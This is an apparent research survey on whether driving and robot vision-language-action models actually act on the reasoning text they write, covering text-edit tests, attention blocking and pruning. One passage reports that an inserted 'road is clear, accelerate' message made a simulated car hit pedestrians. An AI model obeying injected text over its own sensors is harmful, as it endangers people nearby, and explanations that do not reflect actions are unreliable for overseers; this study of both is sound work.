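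The model families are harder to compare because the decision edits replaced different shares of their text. The edits replaced Alpamayo's entire sentence, but only the part of AutoVLA's longer reasoning that justifies the action, and only the justification that follows ORION's recommended action. AutoVLA's path may depend on its description of the scene, which the decision edits left unchanged but deletion removed. Replacing its whole chain of reasoning with one from another scene would test this. If ORION could still attend to its recommendation, that would help explain its small response to the edits.

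The edits also change the decision and its reason together. In one example, a nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left. The path would change just as much if it depended only on the stated maneuver as it would if it depended on the stated position of the truck.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, tested ORION and both Alpamayo models in the driving simulator CARLA and found a similar contrast. They took a text that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step on an empty road. It shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a string that repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres. The text affects ORION's action, but not through its meaning. A test that only checked whether replacing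 the text changed the planned path would have missed that the meaning had no effect.

On the same road, a sentence about a car ahead shortened Alpamayo-1.5's planned distance over two seconds by 0.391 metres, and a sentence telling it to accelerate lengthened it by 0.083 metres. When the simulator carried out the plans, the car given the braking sentence was 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. Alpamayo-R1 responded three to five times more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues treat the Alpamayo figures as upper bounds because the models were trained on real camera images, and CARLA's artificial images probably weaken the effect of vision on the plans.

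### Turns, nudges and curved roads

AutoVLA's path matched its stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, and the median end points of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart. On the second dataset, the path matched in 66 of 74 scenes. A common cause would produce both this agreement and the small response to edits. For example, when the scene and the route instruction indicate a left turn, that information shapes the text and also reaches the action tokens directly.

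Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median end points of paths described as "left" and "right" differed by 0.01 metres. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction gives almost no information about where the car will go.

Road curvature could explain much of this. Manalu and colleagues read the side from the sideways position of the path's end point, with no correction for the shape of the road. Alpamayo's vocabulary of driving decisions includes the in-lane nudge, a temporary shift within the lane to leave more room around an obstacle. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.9 metres wide can move at most 0.8 metres from the centre without crossing a line. Now suppose the road bends. After a distance *d* on a curve of radius *R*, a car has moved sideways by about

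*d*² / (2*R*).

At 10 metres per second, a car travels 60 metres in six seconds. On a gentle curve with a radius of 600 metres, it ends up 3 metres to one side of its original heading. If the road bent to the right, a car that nudged left as described in its text would still end up on the right. It might also have returned to the centre of the lane by then, since a nudge is temporary. If most of the 155 statements are nudges, the measure would give about 50% even for a model that carried out every one.

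Manalu and colleagues do not report how many of these statements concern nudges, but all their printed examples for Alpamayo-1.5 do. AutoVLA's 7-metre separation suggests that its statements mostly concern real turns, for which the end point is a good guide. The two models commit to a side in different scenes and for different manoeuvres, which can explain the difference between them. The roads cannot explain it, because AutoVLA matched its stated side in 89% of cases on the same dataset. Measuring each path's distance from the centre of its lane would settle the matter, as would comparing the paths that one model produces in the same scene with "left" and with "right" in its text.

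Agreement about speed is also hard to measure. When Nguyen and colleagues compared stated and planned speed changes 10 to 20 metres before a stopped car, ORION's outputs agreed 92% of the time and Alpamayo-1.5's only 13%. They attribute Alpamayo's low scores at close range to timing, because the car brakes early and is soon crawling while the text still calls for braking. A person watching would probably not consider that a contradiction.

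### Removing the object named in the text

The text edits did not change the scene, so Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the words depend on what is in it. They erased the object each model had named as relevant to its action. They located each object with an automatic detector, corrected the outlines by hand, and filled the gap with software that also removes shadows and reflections. This gave 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. Each model then wrote new text and planned a new path.

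None of the new texts treated the erased object as present, but the new path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described a nudge to the right around a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, the text described a nudge to the left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed nearly the same. Curvature can't explain this case, because the road was the same both times. The researchers checked for such mismatches by eye and give no rate, so it is unclear how common they are.

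Erasing an object could not show that the words or the path depend on each other, even if they had always changed together, because the model produces both from the edited image. *Lost in Fog* (2026) has the same limitation. It applied eight disturbances, such as fog and sensor noise, to 1,996 driving clips. The path moved by 21.82 metres on average when the explanation changed, and by 4.13 metres when it stayed the same. A changed explanation may therefore be a useful warning that the path is unreliable, but a disturbance strong enough to change the text is probably strong enough to change the path directly.

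To separate the two routes, an experimenter has to cross the edits. Let *I* be the original image and *z* its text, and let *I*′ and *z*′ be the versions after the truck has gone. Then

bypass effect = ADE(path from *I*′ and *z*, path from *I* and *z*),

effect through the words = ADE(path from *I*′ and *z*′, path from *I*′ and *z*).

The first line changes only the image and keeps the old text, while the second changes only the text and keeps the new image. Manalu and colleagues compare the path from *I*′ and *z*′ with the path from *I* and *z*, so their comparison mixes the effects of the image and the text.

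*CausalDriveBench* describes a change to the scene in words, such as a red light in place of a green one, instead of editing the image. It has 1,000 reference paths for these altered scenes. Most driving models either overreacted to the change or produced nearly the same path as before. The models' accuracy on questions about causes had no significant correlation with the accuracy of their paths, so a model's ability to explain a scene poorly predicts how it would drive through an altered one.

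### Should a driver ignore a false sentence?

Most of these experiments are open to a reasonable objection. If the cameras show a clear road and someone inserts a sentence about a pedestrian, a good driver should trust the cameras. A small response to false text might therefore mean that the model correctly relies on the cameras, not that its explanations have little effect on its actions. On this view, AutoVLA's low sensitivity is a strength, and Alpamayo-1.5's higher sensitivity is a hazard.

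Nguyen and colleagues' results partly support this view. They placed obstacles in the simulated road while continuously inserting a message that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. Without the message, Alpamayo-1.5 always stopped. With it, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When a stopped car filled the lane, the message had no effect. The text's influence therefore depends on how clear the visual evidence is, and a model that seems to ignore its text in an obvious scene may follow it in an ambiguous one. There were few trials, however, and the unfamiliar simulator images may have made the pedestrians harder for the model to detect.

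The objection is about how safely the car drives, though, not whether its text explains the driving. If the path stays the same whatever the sentence says, the sentence did not produce the path, even when ignoring it was wise. Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which tight coupling passes errors in the text on to the car, while loose coupling makes the text an unreliable account of the action.

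An experimenter can avoid the problem by inserting text that matches what the cameras show, since a good driver should follow it. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's mistaken reasoning with correct reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 was about to turn left on a yellow arrow, but it wrote that it should accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers inserted a corrected sentence about the arrow, the car slowed to a stop. The distance between the human driver's path and the closest of six sampled paths fell from 8.83 to 2.02 metres.

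They then automated the correction with a second model, which estimates, word by word, whether the reasoning is likely to go wrong and, if so, steers the choice of the next word without changing the driving model's weights. The share of correct reasoning, as judged by a language model, rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. Over 888 simulated drives, the car's greatest distance from the human path fell on average from 28.04 to 26.38 metres. The collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

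In the 300 hardest drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers chose these drives because the uncorrected model strayed more than 30 metres from the human path, so a fresh run would probably have gone somewhat better anyway. Even so, only the text differed between the corrected and uncorrected models, and the car braked more when the text mentioned braking more often.

Another fair test would use scenes with several acceptable actions. In the earlier example of the fallen branch, the camera images give no reason to prefer either side, so a sensible driver can follow a sentence that names either one. If the path still didn't match the sentence, good judgement would not explain the mismatch.

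### Robots that write a plan first

In Zawalski and colleagues' original work on embodied chain-of-thought, success on the robot's hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when people corrected its written reasoning once per attempt. This result is encouraging, though the inserted text was true in this test too, so following it was the right thing to do.

Duan and colleagues proposed a measure called action faithfulness. They interrupt the model after *i* of its *N* reasoning steps, force it to act at once, and compare this action *A*ᵢ with the action *A* that follows the complete reasoning:

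AFᵢ = ‖*A*ᵢ − *A*‖₁.

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the numbers that make up the two actions. A score of zero means the remaining steps made no difference to the action, and Duan and colleagues count a higher score as more faithful. On simulated tasks, the score was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, meaning its action at that point was already close to its final action. The researchers suspect this is because the model started out as OpenVLA, which learned to act without reasoning.

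The measure withholds text, so it has the same weakness as the deletion test. It would rate AutoVLA, which reacts strongly to missing text but weakly to changed decisions, as more faithful than Alpamayo-1.5, which does the opposite. It also has no paraphrase control, so it cannot rule out that the action changed because an interrupted chain is an unusual input, rather than because the missing steps were important.

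Ordinary embodied chain-of-thought took about 5 seconds for each control step. Fast ECoT cut this to 2.2 seconds by generating all the reasoning steps and the action in parallel, each with access to the text from the previous control step. Average success rose from 70.3% to 80.0%. With this design, the text and action within a control step are parallel outputs, and the action can draw on the previous step's text but not the current step's. This often matters little because only 8.4% of the plan changes from one step to the next, but it matters more when something unexpected happens. A version that updates the reasoning in the background took 0.7 seconds per step and had lower action faithfulness in general, probably because its text was more out of date.

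Two groups reached nearly opposite conclusions about DeepThinkVLA, another robot model that reasons before acting. Karnik and colleagues replaced its reasoning in 100 simulated episodes. The model succeeded in 86% with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences is statistically significant. The edits changed the gripper's commands in at least about a fifth of cases, but not in the direction the text specified.

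They also tracked the gripper after each statement that it would grasp or release something. It moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the other way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres in 76.1%. The 9.0% may overstate the mismatch, because the robot writes new text every ten movements, and a gripper that is still approaching a cup, or already holding it, does not need to close. The cases in which the gripper did move are more informative, and only 37.5% of those movements were in the stated direction.

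Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. All ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot cannot identify its task from the image alone. Each row of the table covers 600 episodes.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
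| Objects swapped | The model's own, based on the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Text the model wrote for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows use the same wrong instruction but different reasoning. Correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks. Success was still 38.0 points lower than with a correct instruction, although Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. Part of the 38-point gap probably comes from the bypass path, because the action decoder still had the wrong instruction. Part may come from the conflict between the instruction and the reasoning, or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning.

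The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if DeepThinkVLA uses its reasoning mainly when nothing else identifies the goal. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the decoder could get the goal from it. Trinh and colleagues removed the goal from everywhere except the reasoning. In their earlier runs with correct instructions, swapping objects in the reasoning lowered scores by 19.3 points on these ten tasks, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the type of task reveals more about what to do.

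Other robot models may weigh their reasoning and instructions differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an experiment that paired GraspVLA's reasoning with instructions for a different task. The model completed the task in its reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one in its instructions.

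## Must the action read the words, or is learning to write them enough?

DeepThinkVLA completed its simulated tasks about as often without its reasoning text as with it, as long as its instruction was intact. If other models behave the same way, generating text before every action mostly slows the robot down. Yet robot models trained to reason in words usually outperform others, so the text must help at some point.

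Lu and colleagues describe three roles for the text a model writes. It can be a training target, an input to the action at run time and, on long tasks, a memory of things the cameras no longer show, such as how many times the robot has pressed a button. Their model, TacitVLA, uses text as a training target and a memory but hides the current text from the action expert.

### One cell of the attention mask

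Lu and colleagues trained three versions of one architecture, a backbone with an action expert. Each training sequence begins with the context, which includes the camera images, the state of the robot or car, and the instruction. The reasoning text comes next, followed by the recorded action in the form of tokens. The action expert's own positions, where it turns random noise into a continuous action, are at the end. The loss is

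*L* = *L*(continuous action) + *λ* *L*(reasoning text, action tokens).

The backbone learns to predict both the text and the action tokens, but only the action expert's output controls the robot. The table shows which parts of the sequence each component can attend to.

| Component | Context | Reasoning text | Action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone, generating the text | Yes | Earlier words | No |
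| Backbone, predicting action tokens | Yes | Yes | Earlier tokens |
| Action expert, explicit reasoning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Action expert, TacitVLA | Yes | No | No |

TacitVLA differs from the explicit-reasoning version only in that its action expert can't read the text. The text can't reach the action expert indirectly either. The backbone processes the sequence from left to right, and the context comes before the text, so the context's states contain nothing from the text.

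The third version trains without reasoning text and serves as the baseline.

TacitVLA's training still links words to actions in one way. The backbone predicts the action tokens after the reasoning text, so it is trained to derive an action from the words. This is a closer link than co-training on two separate tasks would give.

### Similar scores at lower latency

Lu and colleagues used four benchmarks. The RoboMME counting tasks require a robot to keep track of repeated actions or events, and RMBench tests memory over long tasks. LIBERO-Plus changes familiar simulated tasks, for example by moving the camera or the robot's starting position. The fourth benchmark is a driving test that covers 441 simulated scenes. Latency is the time from an observation until the next action is ready.

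| Benchmark | No reasoning (%) | Explicit reasoning (%) | TacitVLA (%) | Latency, explicit (ms) | Latency, TacitVLA (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME counting | 79.0 | 86.7 | 89.5 | 220 | 127 |
| RMBench | 60.4 | 77.0 | 77.5 | 236–294 | 169–171 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 497 | 147 |
| Closed-loop driving | 46.4 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 269 | 127 |

TacitVLA scored about as well as explicit reasoning on all four, and its latency was up to 3.4 times lower. Its 2.8-point lead on RoboMME is probably not a real advantage. The researchers trained each version with three values of *λ* and reported the best result. With *λ* at 0.1, explicit reasoning led 86.7% to 85.5%. The error ranges come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much scores would vary between training runs of the same version.

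Explicit reasoning and TacitVLA have similar totals on LIBERO-Plus because two large differences nearly cancel. When the camera moved, explicit reasoning succeeded in 51.5% of cases, compared with 42.2% for TacitVLA and 41.0% without reasoning. When the sensor input changed, TacitVLA succeeded in 60.0%, compared with 51.1% for explicit reasoning and 51.7% without reasoning. Each category has about 1,600 cases, so the choice of cases is unlikely to explain gaps of nine points, though differences between training runs might. If the camera result is real, run-time text helps when the viewpoint is unfamiliar, perhaps because it restates where the objects are.

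Writing out the reasoning at run time may make driving safer, although the driving scores don't show it. With explicit reasoning, the car covered 1.01 kilometres per infraction (a collision it caused or a departure from the road), compared with 0.87 kilometres both with TacitVLA and without reasoning. The evidence is weak because the simulator ran each scene only three times.

Lu and colleagues' results show only that learning to generate the words can be enough for a model to act well. As with Song and colleagues' driving models, equal scores do not show that the explicit-reasoning version ignores its text. Lu and colleagues did not edit the text to test this.

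### Can TacitVLA's words explain its actions?

On LIBERO-Plus and in driving, TacitVLA normally generates no text at run time. If someone wants text to inspect, the model can generate it after computing an action. The text generator then continues from the same stored context states that the action expert used, but it does not receive the finished action.

The words therefore come after the action but don't depend on it, and the current action doesn't depend on them, so this is a shared-trunk design rather than an act-first one. In driving, the model also samples the text and the path separately. Even if both heads were perfectly trained, the text could describe passing an obstacle on one side while the path goes around the other.

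The text may still explain the action correctly, because both outputs start from the same context states, and training on the text changed those states in ways that improved the action. But this improvement doesn't show that the text describes the features that determined the action.

Lu and colleagues generated text after each action for a few example episodes and printed it beside the camera images, but they did not measure how often TacitVLA's text matches its actions. They suggest that such text could help people interpret the model in safety-critical settings like driving, but leave this to future work.

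The two reasoning versions would suit a test of whether the text agrees with the action. An experimenter could record the text and the path in scenes with several acceptable manoeuvres, then count how often they match in each version. Because the versions differ in one cell of the mask, a consistently higher count with explicit reasoning would suggest that access to the words keeps the action in line with them. The test would need several training runs of each version to rule out chance.

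### When earlier words become memory

On RoboMME's counting tasks and RMBench, TacitVLA's words do affect actions, but only later ones. The model keeps a ledger, a written list of the subtasks it has attempted. If *M*ₜ is the ledger at step *t* and *r*ₜ is the new entry, then

*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ followed by *r*ₜ.

The action at step *t* can depend on *M*ₜ but not on *r*ₜ. The backbone writes the new entry while the robot carries out that action, and the entry joins the context for the next step. Changing the entry before that step could therefore alter the next action.

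The ledger made a large difference on one RMBench task. The robot sees two numbers, presses one button as many times as the first number and another as many times as the second, then presses a third to confirm. The ledger is the only record of how many presses it has made. The robot succeeded 7.7% of the time without reasoning, 73.3% with explicit reasoning and 74.3% with TacitVLA. On the other three RMBench tasks, the three versions scored within about a point of each other.

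This task accounts for 16.7 of the 17.1 points by which TacitVLA beats the no-reasoning version on RMBench, the largest gain in the study. The no-reasoning version had no ledger, so this gain, like the one on RoboMME counting, combines the effects of memory and of training on the text. LIBERO-Plus and driving involve no ledger, so their gains of 5.3 and 6.1 points are better estimates of what training on the text adds by itself.

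Words that influence later actions can still be wrong about earlier ones. In the button task, TacitVLA's final ledger matched the instructed number of presses in 99.7% of episodes, but the robot succeeded in only 74.3%. In every failure, the arm pressed the wrong number of times while the ledger showed the right number. Each entry names the subtask the robot attempts, not its outcome, so even a failed grasp adds an entry. Explicit reasoning, which gives the action expert the current entry, did not solve the problem. Its ledger accuracy was the same and its success rate was slightly lower.

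### Other models that leave out the text

Chen and colleagues had already compared several ways of using reasoning text in training. In their co-training method, half of each batch trained the model to generate reasoning and half trained it to act. In pre-training, the model learned first to reason and then to act. With reasoning dropout, the reasoning text came before the action in the training sequence, but the researchers left it out of some examples so the model also learned to act without it.

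They tested the models on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, and tested the most promising models on a physical robot with tasks based on the Bridge dataset.

| Training method | Text at run time | LIBERO-90 success (%) | Physical robot success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | No | 67.4 | 50.5 |
| Co-training | No | 69.3 | Not tested |
| Pre-training | No | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Reasoning dropout | No | 76.4 | 60.4 |
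| Embodied chain-of-thought | Yes | 76.6 | 77.5 |

Co-training added only 1.9 points. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to reason and to act with largely separate parameters, as the two-unit network does, but they did not look inside the model to check. Models whose training sequences put the text before the action gained much more. TacitVLA's backbone also learns to predict actions after the text. This may be why it improved more than the co-trained model, though the two studies also used different models and data.

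Another experiment replaced the reasoning with empty "thinking tokens", which gave the model more computation but no content. Success on LIBERO-90 fell to between 63.4% and 63.9%. The improvement from reasoning therefore seems to come from its content, not from a longer sequence.

On LIBERO-90, reasoning dropout did almost as well as generating the text, but on the physical robot it scored 17 points lower. The largest losses included tasks with unusual objects. When the instruction was to reach for a ketchup bottle, a wrench or a mallet, the robot succeeded 66.7% of the time with run-time text and 22.2% with dropout. Without the text, it tended to pick the wrong object or hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues think LIBERO-90's reasoning is repetitive enough for a model to internalize, while Bridge is too varied.

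This is a reason to be cautious about extending TacitVLA's LIBERO-Plus result to physical robots. TacitVLA's driving result is some evidence against that caution, because the model learned from 3.8 million varied events. Chen and colleagues' comparison is also less controlled, because the dropout model and the model that always had reasoning differed in their mixture of training examples as well as in their run-time text.

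Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained one model to work in three modes, selected by a label in the input. In "act" mode it produces an action directly, and in "think" mode it generates text first. In "follow" mode it receives detailed instructions, such as "move left", instead of the task description.

On nine simulated tasks, the model in act mode generally did better than a separately trained embodied chain-of-thought model, and it produced actions three times as fast. On three of the hardest tasks, act and think modes performed similarly. But the model did better when a program that knew the correct next steps supplied the text. Text could therefore improve the model's actions, even though the text it generated itself did not.

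Comparing two modes of one model removes differences between training runs, but this model was trained to act both with and without text, so the result may not apply to a model that always acts with text. The comparison with embodied chain-of-thought is weaker because the two models were trained on different mixtures of examples.

Mazzaglia and colleagues suggest using think mode to inspect the model's intentions. In think mode, the model writes text before it computes an action. If the robot had already computed its movement in act mode, switching to think mode afterwards would produce a plausible reason that the movement never depended on.

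*π0.5* (2025) provides similar evidence from a household robot model, which turns a command such as "clean the bedroom" into a subtask such as "pick up pillow", then computes a movement from the subtask. The full system performed best in mock homes. The same model without subtask text at run time came second, ahead of versions that received their subtasks from GPT-4 or a human expert. A model that had never trained on subtasks did significantly worse.

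Here the researchers switched off the text in a model that had learned to use it. The action expert then worked from a broad command instead of its usual specific subtask. This change may have lowered its success, so the experiment probably overstates how much a model trained without the text as an input would need it.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) likewise argues that reasoning helps by shaping a model's representations. Its model also uses reasoning dropout, but Lu and colleagues point out that the paper's comparison changes both how the model decodes actions and whether it generates text.

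### The cost of waiting

Designers have a strong reason to separate words from actions, because generating text slows the model down. In LIBERO, a robot carries out five movements in 250 milliseconds and then needs new ones. TacitVLA produces them in 147 milliseconds, while the version that writes out its reasoning takes 495. The driving simulator requires a new plan every 100 milliseconds. TacitVLA is slightly too slow at 127, and the explicit version takes 269. Generating the text accounted for 53% of the explicit version's latency in driving and 70% on LIBERO.

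When TacitVLA needs text as memory, it generates the text while the robot is moving. Its latency is then

*T*(action) + max(0, *T*(text) − *T*(movement)),

where each *T* is the time that step takes. On RoboMME, an entry takes 93 milliseconds and the movements take 800, so the next action never has to wait for the text.

Asynchronous designs let the backbone and the action module run at different speeds, so the action module uses the backbone's latest finished output, even if the scene has changed since. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the action module reuses a stored interpretation of the scene for several control steps. The justification is that consecutive camera frames usually differ little, while movements need frequent updates. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) describes an action module that combines the current camera images with the stored states of the latest reasoning text.

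A simple model shows what the delay does to the match between words and actions. Suppose the backbone takes *D* seconds to generate a text, then immediately starts the next one from a new image. After a relevant change in the scene, an average of *D*/2 seconds pass before the next text begins, and another *D* before it is ready. If such changes occur every *T* seconds, and *T* is at least 2*D*, the text is out of date for a fraction

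1.5*D* / *T*

of the time. If the robot's subtask changes every 10 seconds, a text that takes 1 second to generate is out of date 15% of the time. One that takes 5 seconds, about as long as ordinary embodied chain-of-thought, is out of date 75% of the time.

Old text can still influence the action. Suppose a robot has just grasped a cup, but the stored instruction is still to move towards the cup. If the arm keeps moving towards the cup, it follows the text and makes a mistake. If it lifts the cup, it acts correctly on the new image but no longer matches the text. Training on delayed text would probably favour the second behaviour, since the recorded movements fit the current scene better than the old text does. That would make the action depend more on the bypass path.

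Delay also makes it harder to choose which text to show a user. The newest text describes the scene best, but the current action may have used an earlier text. To investigate a failure, an engineer would need a log of the text available to each action and the time of the image that text was based on.

Even without a delay, an explanation may not match the action if the two are based on different inputs. In *Guide, Think, Act*, the reasoning module uses the main camera, while the action module also receives images from a wrist camera and the robot's own state. If only the wrist camera shows a cup slipping, the gripper can tighten in response, but the reasoning module has no information about the slip to include in its explanation.

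Duan and colleagues found mixed effects on success when they moved reasoning into the background. On a simulated set of tasks that depends heavily on where objects are, success fell from 83% with Fast ECoT to 75% with the background version. They suggest outdated text as a cause, though with 100 trials for each version, the difference could be due to chance. On a physical robot, the background version had the highest average success, 70.0%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary embodied chain-of-thought, and cut the time per step from 5.6 to 0.7 seconds. A developer who chose by speed and success on the physical robot would pick this version and might never notice its lower action faithfulness in simulation.

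## Do the words and the action use the same internal parts of the model?

Overwriting a model's words and observing its action cannot show whether both came from the same internal computation. *CausalDriveBench* concluded from such a test that driving models produce their text in parallel with the path. But a model could first form an internal decision to brake for a pedestrian, then derive both the path and the sentence from it. Overwriting the sentence would leave the path unchanged, even though the original sentence correctly explained why the car braked. The test would give the same result if the path and the sentence came from unrelated computations, so telling these cases apart requires evidence from inside the network.

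Two outputs share parameters when the same weights help compute both. A language model uses the same weights to translate a poem and to add two numbers, so shared parameters are little evidence about how it produced any one answer. Two outputs share the computation behind a decision when, for a given input, one internal state causes both, so that changing that state changes both to match. The two-unit network has a shared trunk, but its action depends on the slowing unit and its words depend on the pedestrian unit, so they do not share the computation behind the decision.

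### Removing parts of a driving model

Researchers at KAIST and LG Innotek mapped which components each output needs while trying to make Alpamayo-1.5 smaller. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, they scored two kinds of unit in its 36-layer backbone: attention heads, each of which computes its own set of attention weights, and channels in the layers that process each position separately. They multiplied each unit's output by a gate *α*, which is 1 in normal use and 0 if the unit is gone. The unit's importance for a loss *L* is

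importance = (1/*N*) Σ |∂*L* / ∂*α*|,

averaged over *N* = 100 driving clips. If the slope is −0.02, removing the unit should raise the loss by about 0.02. The researchers scored every unit twice, once with the loss for the reasoning text and once with the loss for the path.

The two rankings largely agree up to layer 21 and then diverge. In the late layers, the text loss depends mostly on positions that hold words, while the path loss also depends on positions that hold images and the car's past motion. At the positions of the reasoning text, the rankings disagree through much of the backbone. The states at these positions help predict the next word and also supply information to the action expert, and a unit can matter for one use and hardly at all for the other.

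The researchers then removed the lowest-ranked 40% or 50% of units in every layer, without retraining. The table lists the average displacement error of the best of six sampled paths, the loss on sentences that the full model had written, and the share of correct answers to questions about driving videos.

| Units kept | Share removed | Path error (m) | Text loss | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
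| All | None | 0.842 | 0.175 | 73.2 |
| Most important for the text | 40% | 1.584 | 0.313 | 30.2 |
| Most important for the path | 40% | 1.008 | 0.586 | 37.0 |
| Important for either | 40% | 0.950 | 0.252 | 68.8 |
| Most important for the text | 50% | 5.151 | 0.540 | 27.0 |
| Most important for the path | 50% | 2.822 | 1.852 | 1.6 |
| Important for either | 50% | 1.237 | 0.376 | 47.4 |

At 40%, the damage is selective. Keeping the text's units added 0.742 metres to the path error and 0.138 to the text loss, while keeping the path's units added 0.166 metres to the path error and 0.411 to the text loss. This is a double dissociation like the one Saha and colleagues found between subspaces. Neither version can still answer questions about a scene, judged against the 37.6% that a model would score by always answering "yes". The version that kept the text's units can therefore still assign high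 probability to its usual driving sentences without recognizing much of what is on the road.

At 50% pruning, keeping the path's units no longer protects the path. The paper links this to the collapse of the text, which the action expert attends to. Another possible cause is that the scores estimate the effect of removing one unit while all the others remain. Those estimates are unreliable once half the units are gone. Giving the pruned model the full model's sentences would show how much of the damage comes through the text.

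In some simulated scenes, a pruned model produced text with the right intention but still crashed. The version that kept the text's units hit a slowing vehicle ahead, although its text, like the full model's, was about keeping its distance. These examples were selected, and there is no count of how often this happens. They also don't prove that the text and the action came from separate decisions. "Keep distance" is compatible with many strengths of braking, so pruning may have preserved a shared decision to slow down and damaged only the part of the model that turns that decision into a precise path.

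Overlap between the rankings is equally hard to interpret. A head that detects the edges of objects would rank high for both outputs without contributing to any decision. In the trunk whose units hold the sum and the difference of the two features, removing either unit damages both outputs, even though each output depends on a different feature. The depth at which the rankings start to differ also varies, and in a smaller model, Alpamayo 2 Edge, the rankings of attention heads already differ in the early layers.

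### Blocking the routes to the action

Blocking an attention route cuts off only one source of information and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It is a stronger test than adding up attention weights, as Song and colleagues did, because it changes what the action decoder receives. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports blocking routes in two robot models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. Neither model wrote an explanation, so the text in these tests is the user's instruction. The results therefore show what information the action decoder uses, but not whether the model would use the same information to write an explanation.

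The table gives success rates over 200 episodes for two sets of simulated tasks. All LIBERO-Goal tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the goal. LIBERO-10 tasks are longer.

| Blocked route | π0.5, Goal (%) | π0.5, LIBERO-10 (%) | OpenVLA, Goal (%) | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 93.5 | 74.5 | 58.0 |
| From text to action | 96.5 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
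| From images to action | 4.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Between images and text | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Between images and text, and from text to action | 10.5 | 71.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5's action expert doesn't need direct access to the text, but the model fails when images and text cannot exchange information beforehand. Most likely, the states at the image positions pick up the instruction and the action expert gets it from there. The place where information enters the network is therefore a poor guide to where the action decoder finds it. An experimenter who blocked only the text positions would wrongly conclude that the instruction has no effect.

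Blocking can also do damage unrelated to the missing information. On LIBERO-10, π0.5 never succeeded when only the route between images and text was blocked, but it succeeded in 71.5% of episodes when the route from text to action was blocked too. Across four sets of tasks, hiding all text positions from its action expert lowered the success rate by an average of 13.8 percentage points, while hiding only the words of the instruction lowered it by 1.3. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from hiding the start marker and the line break around the instruction, which carry no meaning.

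Shi and colleagues also compared internal states using centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* and *Y* hold two sets of states for the same examples, one example per row and with each column's average subtracted, then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

A score of 1 means both sets arrange the examples the same way, apart from rotation and scale. By this measure, robot training changed mainly the text states of π0.5 and the visual states of OpenVLA.

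A high CKA score between the states behind the words and those behind the action would not show that they share a computation. In the two-unit network, the slowing unit and the pedestrian unit have a CKA of exactly 1 on the training data because they always coincide there. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared representation and behaviour layer by layer, and warns that a change in representation may not affect behaviour. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that instructions are easy to decode from a robot model's states even when the images already reveal the task and the instructions therefore affect its behaviour less.

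### When reasoning data lowers manipulation skill

*DualVLA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes "action degeneration", in which a robot model becomes worse at handling objects after further training on reasoning and general questions about images. The specialist model succeeded in 56.0% of simulated trials, and the version with reasoning in 53.0%. The researchers take this decline as a sign that reasoning and action rely on shared internal representations.

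The drop is small and uneven. Both figures are averages over nine test settings, and the version with reasoning did better in three of them. On one task that involves picking up a can, it scored 90.8%, compared with 76.0% for the specialist.

Even a large drop would show only that the two kinds of training adjust some of the same weights. After one small training step on the text loss, with step size *η*, the action loss changes by about

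−*η* ∇*L*(action) · ∇*L*(text),

where ∇*L* lists the slope of each loss with respect to every weight. If the two lists point in opposing directions, their product is negative and the action loss rises. The text example and the action example need not have anything in common for this to happen. Some of the added data consists of questions about images with no robot action at all, so interference from those examples cannot come from explaining and making the same decision.

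Fang and colleagues also offer an explanation that doesn't involve conflict between representations. In a kitchen, nearly the same reasoning text accompanies many consecutive movements, so repetitive words dominate the loss. If an example contains 100 words and 7 action tokens, all weighted equally, the actions make up only 6.5% of the terms in the loss. The model may then handle objects worse because it gets less training on actions.

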